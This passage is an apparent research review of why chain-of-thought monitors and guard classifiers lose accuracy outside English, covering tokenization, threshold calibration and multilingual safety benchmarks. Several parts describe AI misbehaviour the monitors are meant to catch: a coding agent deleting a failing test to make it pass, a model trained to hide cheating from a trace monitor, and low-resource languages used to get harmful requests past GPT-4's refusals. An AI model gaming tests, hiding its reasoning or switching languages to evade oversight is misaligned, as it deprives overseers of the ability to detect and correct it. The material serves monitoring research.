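# Which Linguistic Properties Make Reasoning-Trace Monitors Fail in Non-English Languages

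## How reasoning-trace monitors work and where language can affect them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. The text of those steps is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A trace may range from two lines for a school geometry question to pages of plans, false starts and corrections for a long programming job. A reasoning-trace monitor is a second system that reads this text and scores or flags it for misbehaviour, such as an attempt to cause harm or to deceive.

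Developers build and test nearly all reasoning-trace monitors in English. Models also reason in Turkish, Hindi or Chinese, and sometimes switch languages partway through a trace, so a plan that a monitor catches in English may get past it in another language. Because other languages differ from English in several ways at once, including the amount of training text available, the writing system and how words take endings, it is hard to say which differences make monitors fail. It is also hard to say which reported failures come from a single dataset, translation or model. Few researchers have tested monitors directly on non-English traces, and even the basic account of how monitoring works rests mostly on English ones. Most of the evidence on language effects comes from related work: classifiers that screen chat messages, language models that grade other models' outputs, safety benchmarks,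 and experiments on tokenizers, the programs that cut text into the units (tokens) a language model reads.

### Why developers read the traces

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, among others, gave the case for monitoring its standard form. Its main argument is that transformers, the architecture of nearly all leading language models, have to write out long reasoning. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of reasoning it can do in one pass. To reason for longer, the model has to write intermediate results as text and read them back. On a hard enough task, the trace therefore serves as working memory, and a complicated misdeed should leave some evidence in it. A weaker argument is that models tend to write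 out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Researchers had already found traces with lines such as "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

Both reasons assume that a reader can understand the text. Korbak and colleagues expect this by default because models learn from human writing and keep using words roughly as people do. That expectation isn't specific to English, but it concerns the model that writes the trace. The monitor still has to handle whichever language that model uses.

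*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, describes how common it has since become to have a language model review an agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with probes on the model's internal activations, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that had the chain of thought did far better than monitors that had only actions and final outputs. But the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends monitoring as one of several layers of defence, because a harm that takes little reasoning may leave no sign in the trace.

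The newest models' traces are also getting harder to monitor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". In their own tests before release, Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that support monitoring were weakening. This complicates any study of language, because a monitor that misses a bad trace a 2026 model wrote in Swahili might have missed the English version too. Only an English baseline from the same model can show whether it would have.

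### Two kinds of monitor

An LLM monitor is a general language model whose prompt describes the misbehaviour to look for, includes the trace, and asks for a score or a verdict. Much of the early work used monitors less capable than the models they monitored. By December 2026, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the typical arrangement was one frontier AI agent monitoring another. Such a monitor's ability to read Korean or Amharic comes from its general training, and its instructions may well be in English when the trace is not.

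A guard classifier is a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, describes several. Meta made the LlamaGuard series by fine-tuning its Llama models. Google's ShieldGemma covers sexually explicit material, dangerous content, hate and harassment. Alibaba trained Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Ai2 built PolyGuard for 17 languages.

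Most of these systems were built for chat, where they judge a user's request or a model's reply. In a trace, a model may describe a harmful option at length and then reject it, or reach a harmful conclusion through steps that each look harmless. *ReasoningShield* (2025) reports that guards trained on question-and-answer data struggle with reasoning traces. So when a guard fails on a Thai trace, the cause may be the Thai or the difficulty of judging traces in any language. Guards are also limited by their categories. None of ShieldGemma's four clearly covers an agent that quietly disables a safety check, but an LLM monitor can be prompted to look for that. Non-English results from guard classifiers are therefore useful but imperfect evidence about monitors.

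### One trace through the pipeline

Suppose a Turkish-speaking user asks a coding agent to make a failing software test pass. The agent writes in its trace, *Testi silersem hata kaybolur* ("If I delete the test, the error disappears"), and then plans to delete the test. A monitor should flag this trace, but four things happen before it can.

The agent first writes the trace. It might have used English despite the Turkish request, or mixed the two. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) helps show what this choice changes. The Google DeepMind team had a language model grade traces from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether the user can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). In one of their worked examples, an English question about the longest side of a right triangle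 is followed by complete and correct reasoning in German, which gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

Emmons and colleagues assign that zero because they assume the first person to inspect a trace is the user who wrote the prompt, without a translation tool, and because they want an unexpected change of language to count as an anomaly. They allow that a later version might accept any language with plenty of training data. An LLM monitor fluent in German would lose little or nothing if a trace switched to German. Legibility in this sense depends on the reader and coverage on the trace's contents, and a change of language can affect either. In their tests on hard benchmark problems, DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese regardless of the user's language, though its average legibility was still 99.2% of the maximum. The grader found no foreign language in the traces of the other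 four models.

A trace can also leave out what determined the answer, which is a failure of faithfulness, and no monitor can recover what the text lacks. A Turkish trace also differs from the English one in more than wording. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compares traces in different languages and points out that a monitor reads a different text in each language, even when the final answers agree.

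Next, the monitor's tokenizer splits the text into tokens. It may differ from the tokenizer of the model that wrote the trace, so a word that was one token for that model may be four for the monitor. Some scripts break into very small fragments, down to parts of a single character. The extra tokens can also make a trace too long for the monitor. A monitor that can read 8,000 tokens at a time can fit a 6,000-token English trace. If the same content takes 12,000 tokens in another language, a third of it never reaches the monitor. The monitor will then miss the plan to delete the test if it falls in that third, however well it handles the language.

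The monitor then scores the trace. An LLM monitor might return a suspicion rating from 0 to 10, and a guard classifier usually returns a probability that the text is unsafe. At this step, a monitor may lack the vocabulary, misread a negation, or respond more to how unusual the language is than to the content. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) argues that monitoring is more likely to succeed when the trace contains the relevant information in a form the monitor can use. A Turkish trace can contain that information in a form the monitor can't use.

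Last, the system compares the score with a fixed threshold and raises a flag if the score is higher. A flag can block the action, make the agent try again or send the case to a human reviewer. Developers choose the threshold from scores on sample traces, and if those samples were all in English, it may be too high or too low for Turkish. The reviewer may also be unable to read Turkish.

### Recall, false positives and the threshold

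Recall and the false positive rate measure how well a monitor does at a given threshold. Recall is the share of bad traces it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless traces it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both.

An invented example shows two ways another language can damage a monitor. Suppose the scores of harmless English traces follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and the scores of bad traces follow N(2,1). The developer sets the threshold at 1.645. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, the false positive rate is 1 − Φ(1.645), or 5%, and recall is 1 − Φ(1.645 − 2), or 64%.

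In another language, every score might drop by one point because the monitor responds more weakly to all text in that language. Harmless traces would then follow N(−1,1) and bad ones N(1,1). At the old threshold, recall would fall to 26% and the false positive rate to 0.4%. Alternatively, harmless traces might keep their scores while bad ones score only one point higher instead of two, because the monitor picks up less of what makes them bad. Recall would again be 26%, but the false positive rate would stay at 5%.

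| Case | Harmless scores | Bad scores | False positives at 1.645 | Recall at 1.645 | Recall after resetting the threshold to 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | N(0,1) | N(2,1) | 5% | 64% | 64% |
| All scores one point lower | N(−1,1) | N(1,1) | 0.4% | 26% | 64% |
| Gap shrinks from 2 to 1 | N(0,1) | N(1,1) | 5% | 26% | 26% |

Moving the threshold to 0.645 fully corrects the uniform drop in scores, but not the smaller gap between harmful and harmless traces. With the smaller gap, the new threshold would bring recall back to 64%, but the monitor would then flag 26% of harmless traces. Only a better monitor or a more readable trace can restore the information that separated the two groups.

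Both kinds of damage reduce recall at a fixed threshold to 26%, so readers of a study can tell them apart only if it also reports the false positive rate. Among 100,000 traces of which 100 are bad, the English monitor catches 64 bad traces and raises about 5,000 false alarms. After the uniform drop, it catches 26 and raises about 400. The review queue shrinks by more than nine-tenths, which an operator who doesn't know how many bad traces were missed could easily mistake for an improvement. Scores can also shift upward. If every score rose by one point, recall would reach 91% and the monitor would flag 26% of harmless traces.

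Real monitors show the same trade-off between recall and false positives. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to cheat on programming problems while hiding the cheating from a monitor that read only its chain of thought. The monitor caught 1.4% of the cheats, with a false positive rate of 2.9%. One form of further training, meant to make the traces more informative about the output, raised recall to 54.5% but false positives to 20.1%. Adding a constraint on how far the model's outputs could move gave 37.4% recall and 3.9% false positives. Which result is preferable depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Korbak and colleagues point out that even a high false positive rate may be tolerable when the agent can easily try again. The monitor stayed frozen throughout, so recall rose only because the model writing the traces changed. A fall in recall in another language therefore doesn't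 by itself show that the monitor reads that language badly.

Resetting a threshold is also harder in practice than in the example. It requires harmless traces in the language concerned, and many of them if the target is strict. Two hundred traces are too few to estimate a false positive rate of one in a thousand. The system must also identify the language of each trace, and a trace that switches between languages has no single right answer. With some monitors, nearly every score is close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold between those extremes changes very little. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) compared guards that write out reasoning before their verdict with a simpler classifier that only outputs a label. At a strict false positive rate, the simpler classifier kept far more recall because the reasoning guards' confidence scores bunched at the extremes.

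### Five properties of a language

A language's *resource level* is the amount of text and labelled data available for training models in it. Tens of millions of people speak Yoruba, but the web has only a tiny fraction as much text in Yoruba as in English, and labelled examples of harmful Yoruba text are even scarcer.

*Script* is the writing system, such as Latin, Cyrillic or Devanagari. Serbian speakers use both Cyrillic and Latin, so the same sentence can reach a monitor in either script with no change in vocabulary or grammar.

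*Fertility* is the average number of tokens a tokenizer produces per word in a language. A tokenizer that turns ten English words into 13 tokens and ten Tamil words into 40 has a fertility of 1.3 for English and 4 for Tamil. Fertility depends on the tokenizer as well as the language, so a new tokenizer can change it. It also depends on what counts as a word, which is hard to decide in Chinese or Thai because neither puts spaces between words. Researchers therefore also use the *token premium*, which is the number of tokens a text needs in one language divided by the number its English equivalent needs. A text that takes 250 tokens in one language and 100 in English has a premium of 2.5.

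*Morphology* is how a language builds words from smaller meaningful parts. In the Turkish trace above, *silersem* means "if I delete". Replacing *-er-* with *-mez-* gives *silmezsem*, "if I don't delete". English uses separate words to express the same contrast.

*Word order* is the usual sequence of subject, verb and object, and of the words that modify them. The Japanese sentence *fairu o kesanai* ("[I] won't delete the file") puts the object first, then the verb, and the negation last.

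These properties tend to occur together. Amharic differs from English in all five: it has far less training text, its own script, high token counts, complex word-building and a verb that normally comes last. Some of the overlap comes from tokenization. Developers derive a tokenizer's vocabulary from a body of text, so a language with little text in it gets few whole words of its own and higher fertility. Languages that pack more into each word also tend to have longer words, which take more tokens. Some of the overlap is historical, since many of the languages with the most digital text use the Latin alphabet. Because the properties vary together, they are confounded, and a monitor's poor performance on Amharic doesn't show which of the five is responsible. Finnish and Vietnamese are exceptions to the pattern. Finnish combines complex word-building with the Latin alphabet and a fair amount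 of text, while Vietnamese has Latin letters, hardly any word endings and a word order close to that of English.

### Systematic and incidental failures

A failure is systematic if it recurs across models and datasets and a property of the language predicts it. Otherwise it is incidental.

If one guard classifier misses many harmful requests in the Bengali part of one benchmark, the failure is incidental on that evidence. The guard may handle Bengali badly, but it is also possible that a translation program softened the requests until some were no longer harmful, or that the developer's training set had a gap in it. A failure is systematic if, for example, guards from three developers lose recall on two independently written datasets, and the loss grows with the token premium across a dozen languages.

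The test needs both parts. A failure that recurs across several guards can mislead on its own, because developers often train on the same translated data, and the guards may then share a fault unrelated to the language. A correlation in a single experiment can also mislead, because with only four or five languages, some property will nearly always correlate with the results by chance.

The test can show that a failure is systematic without identifying which property causes it. If the loss grows with the token premium, it will probably also grow as training data shrinks, because languages with higher token premiums tend to have less training data.

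## What tests of guard classifiers and LLM judges show outside English

Guard classifiers tend to do worse outside English. The size of the drop depends heavily on the benchmark, the guard's settings and whether the score measures missed harm or false alarms. Most of the tests use chat prompts and replies. Among those discussed here, only *TRACE* does not, and its prompts are all in English or Chinese.

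### One guard, very different scores

Qwen3Guard-8B, the largest of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard models, labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Its loose setting allows controversial text, while its strict setting treats it as unsafe. *SingGuard* (2026), a paper from Ant Group's AI Security Lab, tested both settings on two multilingual benchmarks. PolyGuardPrompts has about 29,000 pairs of prompts and replies in 17 languages, taken from human-checked machine translations of an English dataset and real conversations in several languages. RTP-LX has toxic prompts in 28 languages.

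The usual score in such tests is F1, which combines precision (P), the share of flagged texts that are harmful, with recall (R), the share of harmful texts that are flagged. F1 equals 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only when both are high. On prompts, the loose setting scored 0.84 on PolyGuardPrompts and 0.52 on RTP-LX. The RTP-LX score was lower because recall was 35%, compared with 75% on PolyGuardPrompts. Precision was slightly higher on RTP-LX, at 98% compared with 95%.

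*SingGuard* also reports accuracy, which lets us calculate the false positive rate. If a share p of the prompts is harmful, a guard with recall R and precision P misses harmful prompts that make up p(1 − R) of the total and flags harmless ones that make up pR(1 − P)/P. These two shares add up to one minus the accuracy. Solving for p shows that about 43% of the prompts in PolyGuardPrompts are harmful, compared with 75% in RTP-LX. Dividing the share of false alarms by 1 − p gives the false positive rates below.

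| Guard | PolyGuardPrompts F1 | Recall | False positive rate | RTP-LX F1 | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 0.84 | 75% | 3% | 0.52 | 35% | 3% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 0.88 | 87% | 9% | 0.86 | 83% | 29% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.72 | 58% | 2% | 0.45 | 29% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 0.77 | 64% | 2% | 0.55 | 39% | 3% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.50 | 34% | 2% | 0.42 | 27% | 2% |
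| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 0.88 | 87% | 8% | 0.85 | 77% | 13% |
| Granite Guardian | 0.80 | 79% | 15% | 0.88 | 93% | 61% |

In the loose setting, Qwen3Guard has the same false positive rate on both benchmarks, but its recall on RTP-LX is half as high. This resembles the hypothetical case in which harmful text scores closer to harmless text, a problem that changing the threshold can't fix. The strict setting supports this interpretation, since it brings recall on RTP-LX back to 83% but also flags 29% of harmless prompts.

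A guard can get a high F1 on RTP-LX while wrongly flagging many harmless prompts, because three-quarters of the benchmark's prompts are harmful. A guard that flagged every prompt would score 0.86, the same as Qwen3Guard's strict setting. Granite Guardian scores slightly higher while flagging 61% of the harmless prompts. On PolyGuardPrompts, flagging everything would score only 0.60, so an F1 of 0.86 is a good result there but a poor one on RTP-LX.

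It is unclear how much of the gap comes from language, because the scores pool all the languages in each benchmark and the two benchmarks contain different kinds of harm. When *SingGuard* had the guards judge replies instead of prompts, the order reversed, and Qwen3Guard's loose setting scored 0.79 on PolyGuardPrompts and 0.90 on RTP-LX. If the languages in RTP-LX were simply harder for Qwen3Guard, it should have scored lower on that benchmark's replies too.

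The same guard can get different scores on the same benchmark when different teams test it. On RTP-LX prompts, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.64 in *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) but 0.45 in *SingGuard*. The two papers may have used different parts of RTP-LX, or drawn the line between harmful and harmless in different places. Their scores on PolyGuardPrompts nearly agree. In *BABELSAFE*, Qwen3Guard-8B scored 0.79 on RTP-LX prompts, 0.27 on XSafety, a ten-language benchmark, and 0.56 on 315 prompts that switch between languages. PolyGuard scored 0.81 on the mixed-language prompts, so mixing languages doesn't make every guard fail.

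### False alarms in Hindi and Thai

Some guards fail in the opposite direction. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes two guards for user prompts, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. Astroware trained them on 46 languages and reports missed harm and false alarms separately for each language group.

| Language group | Harm missed, 0.8B | False positive rate, 0.8B | Harm missed, 4B | False positive rate, 4B |
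|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3% | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| European and Semitic | 1.0% | 16.2% | 1.3% | 12.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 1.4% | 22.5% | 1.9% | 17.6% |
| Arabic-script | 2.0% | 22.9% | 2.6% | 17.8% |
| Indic | 5.8% | 68.5% | 9.3% | 60.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 8.7% | 62.7% | 12.0% | 52.6% |

In Indic languages, the smaller guard catches 94% of harmful prompts but also flags more than two-thirds of harmless ones, which would make it unusable as a filter. The larger guard raises fewer false alarms but misses more harmful prompts, so some of the difference between the two may come from their thresholds.

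In the table's English row, the small guard flags 22.1% of harmless prompts, about the same as in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic-script languages and more than in European ones. Only the Indic and Southeast Asian groups have clearly higher false positive rates than English. The report's text concludes that every non-English group does far worse, but it compares their rates with an English figure of 4.3% that comes from a different set of benchmarks.

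The Indic and Southeast Asian groups may contain just one language each, Hindi and Thai. The report presents the table as a test on Astroware's own data, but the overall averages fit the language mix of PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark with ten languages from the European group, three from East Asia, and English, Arabic, Hindi and Thai. Weighting each row by its number of languages in that benchmark reproduces all six averages to within a tenth of a percentage point. If the groups do contain only Hindi and Thai, the finding is much narrower, since neither language can represent its region, and Tamil or Vietnamese might give quite different results.

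The way a developer builds the training data can affect whether a guard flags harmless text or misses harmful text. An early HaloGuard design used translations of harmful prompts only, and the guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Astroware then added translations of harmless text, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A guard trained on little harmful Chinese text might instead have missed harmful prompts in Chinese.

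### Benchmarks with local content

Most multilingual benchmarks rely on text translated from English, but Zhao and colleagues generated all of BabelSafe in each language. They took safety rules from 17 regional AI laws and policy documents and used language models to write requests and replies that break or respect those rules. The benchmark covers 13 settings: Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, English, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish, Turkish, and two varieties of French (France and Canada).

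Each request comes in a plain version and a disguised one, which presents the same aim as a professional or bureaucratic enquiry. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 44% of the harmful plain requests and 4% of the harmful disguised ones. Llama Guard 3 fell from 34% to 3%, and PolyGuard from 67% to 21%. All three had false positive rates of 2% or less on the disguised requests, so almost all their errors there were harmful requests they missed. gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, an OpenAI guard that takes a written policy as part of its input, caught 94% of the harmful plain requests and 72% of the disguised ones when given the relevant rule.

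These figures are very low for languages with plenty of digital text, but they are weak evidence about the effect of language itself because they pool all 13 settings, including English. Recall collapses between the plain and disguised versions even though the languages stay the same, so the wording must account for that drop. Many of the rules also cover matters outside a typical guard's fixed categories.

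Zhao and colleagues give scores by language for BabelGuard-7B, the guard they trained partly on BabelSafe data, and the differences are small. F1 ranges from 0.95 to 0.99 on plain requests, from 0.88 to 0.93 on disguised ones and from 0.62 to 0.68 on replies. Turkish matches English almost exactly in all three. French scores highest on plain requests and lowest on disguised ones, so these small differences don't point to a consistently difficult language. A guard with training data in each of these languages can evidently perform about equally well in all of them, at least on test data from the same pipeline.

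*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) covers languages with far less digital text. The team began with English questions from a project in which 155 experts from six African countries, including doctors, teachers and lawyers, wrote prompts to draw out harmful answers. GPT-5 turned each question into a policy of five to eight rules, and two other models wrote conversations in which an assistant either followed the policy or broke it. Google Translate then translated the policies and conversations into Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu. The team dropped pairs that scored low on an automatic measure of translation quality, leaving 2,307 test items.

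Fifteen models judged whether the assistant had broken the policy under three conditions: with everything in English, with only the conversation translated, and with both the conversation and the policy translated. The table gives F1 for seven of the models.

| Model | All in English | Conversation translated | Conversation and policy translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
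| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Qwen (8B) | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (671B) | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Of the 15, all but PolyGuard scored lower outside English. PolyGuard's score was already low in English, where Abdullahi and colleagues found that it missed violations most often. Stable scores across languages can therefore mean equally poor performance in all of them. Guards with fixed categories were also at a disadvantage in every language, because they couldn't use the policy that defined a violation.

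The results for general-purpose models matter most for monitoring, because a model that judges a Zulu conversation against an English policy is doing much the same job as an LLM monitor that reads a Zulu trace with English instructions. All seven general-purpose models tested scored at least 0.94 in English and lost between 11 and 29 points when only the conversation changed language. Translating the policy as well lowered the score further for six of the seven. The comparison isn't exact, because the English test set is slightly larger and bad translations could account for part of the loss. Even so, high scores in English were a poor guide to how these models performed in the other languages.

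### Whether LLM judges agree with themselves

An LLM judge, like an LLM monitor, is a general model with a prompt describing what to assess. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether a judge gives the same verdict on the same answer in different languages. They used parallel texts in 25 languages across five tasks (reading comprehension, mathematics, translation, summarisation and dialogue), though no single task covered all 25. The five judges were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and Aya Expanse, which Cohere trained specifically for multilingual use. Their instructions were in English and named the language of the answer.

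They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for three or more raters, and treated each language as a separate rater. Kappa compares the agreement that actually occurs, P̄, with the agreement that chance alone would produce, Pₑ:

κ = (P̄ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Suppose a judge marks four answers, each in English, German and Telugu. It marks two correct in all three languages, one incorrect in all three, and the last correct in English and German but incorrect in Telugu. The verdicts match for every pair of languages on the first three answers and for one pair in three on the last, so P̄ is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/3)/4, or 5/6. Eight of the 12 verdicts are "correct", so two verdicts picked at random would match with probability (2/3)² + (1/3)², or 5/9. Kappa is then 0.625, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

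The judges scored far below that. The paper's abstract gives an average kappa of about 0.3, but the 25 results in its table for yes-or-no verdicts average 0.24, and those for grades from 1 to 5 average 0.17. GPT-4o was the most consistent overall. Aya Expanse had no clear advantage, and larger versions of Qwen 2.5 weren't reliably more consistent than smaller ones. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grade raised its kappa on reading comprehension from 0.25 to 0.32.

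These numbers make the judges look less consistent than they were. Fu and Liu used only reference answers, so the right verdict was always "correct", and kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every verdict is the same. For example, if a judge assesses ten correct answers in three languages and wrongly rejects two of them in one language each, it is right 28 times out of 30, and pairs of languages agree 87% of the time. But chance agreement is 88%, so kappa is −0.07. In the study, Aya Expanse had a kappa of only 0.30 on reading comprehension, although its accuracy implies that pairs of languages agreed about 96% of the time. GPT-4o had the highest kappa, 0.54 on summaries, with pairs agreeing about 79% of the time.

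The test also included no wrong answers, so it could not measure how often judges approve them, which is the error that matters most in monitoring. A judge that approved everything would have scored 100% for accuracy. The study therefore measures how evenly judges accept good answers, which is closer to a monitor's false positive rate than to its recall.

Fu and Liu also report agreement with English for some languages, using Cohen's kappa, the equivalent statistic for two raters. Spanish and German scored between 0.30 and 0.61 on reading comprehension, while Telugu scored as low as 0.002 on mathematics. Agreement also varied by task, from mostly around 0.2 on mathematics to as high as 0.8 on summaries. All five judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the absolute figures are a poor guide to how a monitor built on a 2026 frontier model would perform.

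### Guards on reasoning traces

*TRACE* tests guards on the text that a monitor would read. Its team, from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and the oil company Aramco, gave four models 1,993 English and Chinese prompts. Two were the small models Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and the others were versions of the same two with refusals suppressed. This produced 5,000 usable sets of prompt, trace and final answer. Three larger models labelled each part safe or unsafe by majority vote, and they labelled 46% of the traces unsafe.

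The 18 guards averaged an F1 of 0.76 on prompts, 0.71 on final answers and 0.66 on traces. Fourteen of them scored highest on prompts and lowest on traces. YuFeng-XGuard-8B was the best on traces, with an F1 of 0.84, but it missed 14% of unsafe traces and flagged 16% of safe ones. Qwen3Guard-8B dropped from 0.88 on prompts to 0.76 on traces. A monitor built from one of these guards would thus have a substantial error rate even before it had to handle an unfamiliar language.

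All 18 guards scored higher on traces from Chinese prompts than on traces from English prompts, by six points on average. This is weak evidence that they read Chinese better. Even WildGuard, whose training data is in English, did better on the Chinese part, which suggests that the Chinese items were easier or included a larger share of unsafe ones. *TRACE* also divides its results by the language of the prompt, so some traces in the Chinese part may be in English.

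The model that wrote the trace could affect a guard's score more than the language of the prompt. WildGuard scored 0.56 on traces from the Qwen models and 0.67 on traces from the Gemma models, while ShieldGemma-9B scored about ten points higher on the Qwen traces. Anyone comparing Hindi traces from one model with English traces from another could easily mistake such a gap for a language effect.

ShieldGemma's errors also differed from one test to another. In the *SingGuard* results, it missed about two-thirds of the harmful prompts in PolyGuardPrompts and raised almost no false alarms. In *TRACE*, it flagged far too much, on prompts as well as traces. A guard that misses harm in multilingual prompts will therefore not necessarily miss it in multilingual traces.

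Length is another difference. Astroware trained HaloGuard on inputs of up to 1,200 tokens, while the *TRACE* models could write up to 6,000. HaloGuard can handle longer text by checking it in overlapping windows and flagging the whole text if any window looks unsafe. A guard that wrongly flags 60% of harmless Hindi prompts could then flag a harmless Hindi trace because of any one of several windows, so its scores on short prompts could overstate how well it would work as a monitor.

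### Which languages do worst

In every test that includes both, guard classifiers and LLM judges do worse in languages with little digital text than in better-resourced ones. In UbuntuGuard, the selected models misjudged 41% of Ewe conversations when the policy was in English, against 19% for Swahili. When the policy was translated too, the error rates were 44% for Nyanja, 42% for Luganda, 32% for Zulu and 24% for Swahili. LLM judges' judgments in Telugu agreed with their English judgments far less than those in Spanish or German did. BabelGuard's scores hardly differ across the languages in BabelSafe, which are all well-resourced. The amount of training data could explain these results, but Ewe and Telugu also differ from English in other ways.

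The finer order is much less certain. Swahili was the easiest African language in both settings, but the hardest changed from Ewe to Nyanja. Nyanja had only 39 test items, while Ewe had 345. For a single model with an error rate of 44%, the margin of error with 39 items is about 16 points either way, enough to overlap with Zulu's result. HaloGuard's two models rank the language groups identically by F1, with Indic last and Southeast Asian just above it. The models share a developer and training data, so their agreement is little more evidence than one model's ranking.

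Hindi and Thai have far more digital text than Ewe or Nyanja, yet HaloGuard's false positive rates suggest that it has serious difficulty with both. No other test here gives separate scores for either language across several guards, so the difficulty may be specific to HaloGuard. UbuntuGuard contains neither language, and PolyGuardPrompts contains none of the ten African languages. Comparing Thai with Ewe would require running the same guards on parallel texts in both, with English as a baseline.

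## The view that scarce training data causes the failures

Guards and monitors learn the boundary between harmful and harmless text from examples. One explanation for their failures outside English is that they saw too few examples in some languages to learn that boundary, and that script and grammar matter little. In *HaloGuard 1.0*, Astroware's team similarly argues that a guard can score well in English and badly in other languages because "its decision boundary was never exercised" in them, not because the underlying model can't reason in them.

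Most of the evidence for this view comes from chat models' refusals of harmful requests and from measurements of those models' internals. None of it comes from monitors reading reasoning traces. Refusals are still informative, because a model has to tell harmful Swahili requests from harmless ones to refuse only the harmful ones, and an LLM monitor needs the same ability to flag a harmful Swahili trace.

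### Safety examples and ordinary text

Astroware's development work supports this view because the team changed the training data while keeping the languages the same. A guard trained only on English data missed a much larger share of harmful prompts in translation than in English. The early version treated non-Latin script as a sign of harm because its training examples were unbalanced.

Other developers have also improved their guards with training data in the target languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes several examples. One of these, SEALGuard, was trained on prompts in nine languages and exceeded LlamaGuard's rate of blocked attacks by 48%. Its training and test prompts came from the same benchmark, which probably inflated its result.

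Astroware's explanation of the false alarms that remained is less convincing. The report attributes the very high rates in Indic and Southeast Asian languages partly to a shortage of harmful examples, which make up 28.7% and 30.1% of the data in those groups, compared with 45.4% in English. But the share is lower still in the European group (26.7%) and in Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%), where the guard raised far fewer false alarms. The total amount of data doesn't explain the difference either, since the average Indic language and the average European one each account for about 1.3% of the training examples. A shortage of harmful examples should also lead to missed harm more than to false alarms, as it did in the English-only guard.

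The view could still be right if "training data" includes ordinary text as well as safety examples. A guard starts from a general model, which learned its languages from web pages and books before any safety training. That model may have been trained on much less Hindi than German. Lemofouet and colleagues list shortages of both kinds of data among the main causes of unsafe behaviour in low-resource languages, and they cite work in which safety training mainly helped languages the model already handled well. If so, a few thousand labelled examples might fix a guard's failures in Hindi but do little for its failures in Ewe.

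### Refusal rates by resource level

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, found that 79% of harmful requests got past GPT-4's safeguards in at least one of four low-resource languages, compared with under 1% in English. The highest rate for a single language was 53%.

Later models differ a good deal by size. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) separates true refusals from answers that are harmless only because the model misunderstood the request or wrote unusable text. In closed-weight models, which are available only through the developer's service, refusals made up 66% to 92% of the harmless answers in every language. In models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, they made up 70% in English but only 23% to 61% in six other languages. These small models could identify the goal of 99% of English requests,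 compared with 10% to 48% of requests in the four lower-resource languages. When a small model gives a harmless answer in one of those languages, it may therefore have simply misunderstood the request.

The most detailed figures by resource level come from Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They gave three open models the same harmful and harmless prompts in 23 languages, mostly translated with Google Translate. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Languages above 1% counted as high-resource, those from 0.1% to 1% as medium, and those below 0.1% as low.

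| Model | Harmful prompts refused, high-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | Harmless prompts refused, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

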